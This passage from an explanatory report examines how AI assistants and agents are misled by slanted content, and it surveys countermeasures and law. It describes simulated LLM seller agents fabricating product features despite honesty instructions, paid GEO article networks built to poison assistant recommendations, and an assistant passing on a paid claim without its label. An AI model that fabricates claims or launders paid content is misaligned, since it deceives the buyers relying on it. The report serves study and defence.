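Hu and Zhao report that open models typically gained two to four points, although the weakest models gained six or seven. Still, no model's average reached 40%, the score it would have gotten by always answering "neutral".

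The filter may have worked simply by making the models answer "neutral" more often. Since neutral was right for 40% of the reports and each of the other ratings for 30%, a model with no skill that gives a neutral answer in a share *n* of cases would have an expected accuracy of:

accuracy = 0.4 × n + 0.3 × (1 − n) = 0.3 + 0.1 × n

GPT-4's share of neutral answers rose by 20 percentage points, which could explain its two-point gain without any better understanding of the companies. Text without strong words could easily cause such a rise.

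The filter also can't distinguish a biased opinion from a useful warning. A sentence about a "disastrous" fall in orders might be the most informative one in the report, and the accuracy scores don't show how many such sentences the filter deleted. The filter would not change a false report written in neutral language.

Hu and Zhao also trained some open models to prefer reasoning that disregarded the analyst, and they report less herding and better accuracy. To produce the preferred examples, they told a model how the share had performed and asked it to reason towards that result. Training on these examples may teach models to disagree with analysts, but also to sound confident about outcomes nobody could have predicted.

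### Keeping the caveats in a summary

The results for summaries are clearer because Lee and colleagues compared every method in their study of company filings using 20-bullet summaries. A method that kept more caveats had to leave out other content, so its flip rate reflects the effects of both.

In one method, the summarising model had instructions to keep the comparisons, warnings and qualifications needed to interpret each important fact. In another, called the audit, two different models wrote summaries under the same instructions. An agent then looked for claims on which the summaries disagreed, searched the original document for the relevant words, read the surrounding passages and chose the summary that the document supported better. The agent could not edit the summaries, because its edits had made the results worse in early trials.

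| What the decision model read | Filings: verdicts flipped | Calls: verdicts flipped | Cost of summarising 300 filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original again | 7.0% | 5.7% | none |
| Ordinary summary | 31.5% | 24.9% | $6.69 |
| Summary told to keep caveats | 21.2% | 22.1% | $8.06 |
| Two models' summaries merged | 25.6% | 21.7% | $9.76 |
| Summary chosen by the audit | 19.5% | 19.9% | $9.07 |

The instruction alone achieved most of the improvement on filings, for less than half a cent extra per document. It helped much less on earnings calls, whose ordinary summaries had lost fewer caveats. The audit improved on the instruction by too little to rule out chance. When the decision model could choose among five verdicts instead of three, the instruction did slightly better than the audit on filings (18.7% against 21.3%).

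Some methods that used fewer resources were harmful. Software that shortened filings by deleting the words it rated least informative flipped between 43% and 50% of verdicts. Filings shortened this way are apparently more misleading than summaries that read well, which can also mislead.

Lee and colleagues tried the audit in a commercial product, which kept the original document whenever it couldn't resolve a difference between the two verdicts. That is sensible, but a model must also read the full document to find such a difference, which reduces the saving.

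All these methods check a summary against its source, but none checks the source itself. If a seller slants the original article, even a perfectly faithful summary will be slanted too.

### Checking who published it

*GEOHunter* makes the case for judging accounts and platforms instead of individual articles. The network it traced changed its headlines after the television broadcast, but its accounts kept publishing in coordinated ways that are harder to hide:

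- On Bilibili, an account promoting a typical client shared 61.5% of its active weeks with another account promoting the same client. Chance alone would have produced 29.4%.
- 14% of the placements checked had a nearly identical headline on another account.
- 68% of the main Bilibili accounts had published a paid placement as their very first article.

Alma Economics also found that shared reviewers helped identify fake product reviews, while analysing the wording did not improve detection. A vendor can get a new writing style from a language model in seconds, but disguising coordination costs money and takes much longer, because each client needs its own accounts with plausible histories.

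The researchers recommend that assistants treat copies and near-copies as one source and consider an account's history as well as the website hosting it. They also want platforms to look for accounts that promote several unrelated clients, use the same headlines as other accounts, or post about a client on the same day as other accounts. Nobody has yet tested whether any of these measures would change what assistants recommend.

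False alarms could be a serious problem, since the study's rule wrongly flagged five of the seven ordinary accounts in its test. That was tolerable for measuring a large network, but a platform that used the rule to ban accounts might silence many honest bloggers, though seven accounts are too few to estimate how many. Ranking flagged accounts lower would be gentler than banning them.

The signals also vary by platform. On 360kuai, the excess of shared weeks was not statistically significant for any single client after correction for multiple testing. A list of known accounts would soon be out of date, since 56% of the Bilibili accounts that joined the network in 2025 published no placements in the last 60 days of the study.

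Platforms have better information than outsiders, and one platform can matter a lot. Assistants cited 13 of the 62 Baijiahao accounts that had promoted the clients in the test questions, but only 4 of the 391 such accounts on Bilibili. Baidu owns both Baijiahao and the assistant Wenxin, so it could screen the accounts and change how Wenxin ranks them. Other companies would have to trace copies on sites they don't control.

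For financial news, Wang and Saxena propose waiting for confirmation from separate outlets. The outlets must be independent, because one person can post the same story under several names. FORGE's agreement filter illustrates the problem with only counting pages. Even with independent outlets, waiting can mean acting too late, because a genuine scoop has only one source at first and the share price may have moved by the time a second outlet confirms it.

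A digital signature from the company would prove who issued a statement, but not that the statement was true, and leaked news would have no signature. Another proposal would limit how much an agent can trade on an unconfirmed report. In the earlier simulation of repeated false good news, the agent put about $16,000 of its $20,000 into a stock. A 10% limit would have cut that to $2,000, but it would have cut a purchase based on true news by just as much. Wang and Saxena describe software for comparing such defences but give no results for signatures, separate outlets or trading limits.

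### Reputation when AI agents do the selling

A marketplace can also punish sellers after the fact. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* simulates a market in which language models write product listings and compete for buyers. Each seller agent sees only some of its product's true features and can add others to the listing, which count as fabrications if the product lacks them. Under competitive pressure, fabrication rates ranged from 63% to 80%, even though the agents had instructions to be honest.

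In their market for data tools, Tang and colleagues had more success with a single sentence about honesty. The sellers saw real samples of their tools' output, so an honest seller knew what to write. A seller that knows only half of its product's features has to guess the rest or leave gaps that a competitor will fill.

The simulated platform can't check claims, so it relies on complaints. Some misled buyers complain, but so do a few satisfied ones by mistake. If the platform lowered a seller's reputation in proportion to every complaint, honest sellers would suffer too. Reputation runs from 0 to 1 and recovers by a fraction ρ of the missing amount each round. It settles where the recovery equals the penalty:

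ρ × (1 − reputation) = c × rate of mistaken complaints

Here c is the severity of the penalty. If the recovery rate is 0.2, the severity is 1 and 5% of buyers complain by mistake, a completely honest seller would end up with a reputation of 0.75, or 3.75 stars out of five.

The researchers' alternative ignores complaints up to a threshold, τ, and is stricter with highly rated sellers:

penalty = c × (1 + λ × reputation) × max(0, complaint rate − τ)

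They set τ at about 0.075 and λ at about 3.6. A seller with complaints from 7% of buyers loses nothing. If 17.5% complain, a seller with a perfect reputation loses 0.46 × c and one with a reputation of 0.5 loses 0.28 × c. The penalty is harsher for sellers with better reputations to make up for the simulation's assumption that buyers trust a highly rated seller and are less likely to notice or report a false claim.

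The study scores each policy by adding the share of buyers misled to the share of sales that honest sellers lost. With four different models as sellers, the new penalty gave the lowest total of the policies compared and left honest sellers unharmed. It worked best when software also reminded sellers whose ratings had fallen to reconsider what might have caused the drop. Seller agents then fabricated much less when lying lost them sales, but kept fabricating when it didn't. Merely describing the penalty in the instructions did not produce the same self-correction.

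These countermeasures would be harder to make work in real markets. Buyers can't check some claims, such as "organic", even after using the product, so they may never complain. The formula for complaints includes only misled and mistaken buyers, not competitors who file false complaints to damage a rival. Real sellers also control their own agents, so a dishonest seller could switch off the reminder. The penalty would still apply unless the seller could start again under a new name.

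### What the law prohibits

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC)'s Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials took effect in October 2024. It bans businesses from creating, selling or buying reviews by people who don't exist or never used the product, whether a person or a machine wrote them. Businesses also can't pay for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative, or present a review site they control as independent. The FTC can seek civil penalties for knowing violations. In December 2025, it sent warning letters to ten companies.

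The rule covers a fake customer review on a shopping site even if only AI agents read it, because the rule defines reviews by where they appear, not by who reads them. It is less clear whether the rule covers a paid "top ten" article on a blog platform. The article isn't a customer review, and a seller who hires a vendor may not control the account that publishes it. The FTC could still treat the article as deceptive under its general powers, but it would probably have to show that the article misled consumers, possibly through an AI assistant's answer.

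The United Kingdom's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has banned submitting or commissioning fake reviews since April 2025, along with reviews that hide a payment. Businesses that publish reviews must take reasonable steps to keep fakes out. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court. In 2025 it also obtained promises from Google and Amazon to do more about fake reviews, after investigations that had begun under older law.

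The British act's duty to keep out fake reviews also applies to information derived from reviews, which seems to include a shop's AI-written summary of customer opinions. The act separately bans paid promotion disguised as editorial content, which resembles what GEO vendors sell.

China has gone furthest in addressing text written for machines. Its Advertising Law requires advertisements to be identifiable, and a 2024 enforcement guide applies this to online content that promotes products without a label. An unlabelled paid article is therefore covert advertising even if it is accurate. After the March 2026 broadcast about fake AI recommendations, the Cyberspace Administration of China began a campaign against misuse of AI. One of its bulletins called malicious GEO marketing a form of data poisoning, according to *GEOHunter*.

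Enforcement there has focused on individual vendors and articles, and the network has kept publishing. The researchers suggest pursuing the agencies and their pools of accounts, since removing one article does little to stop a campaign spread across many accounts.

Disclosure rules also assume that the person making the decision will see the label. An assistant can read a properly labelled advertisement, leave out the label and pass on the claim as its own advice. The shopper would then not know that somebody had paid for the recommendation, even though the advertiser had obeyed the law.
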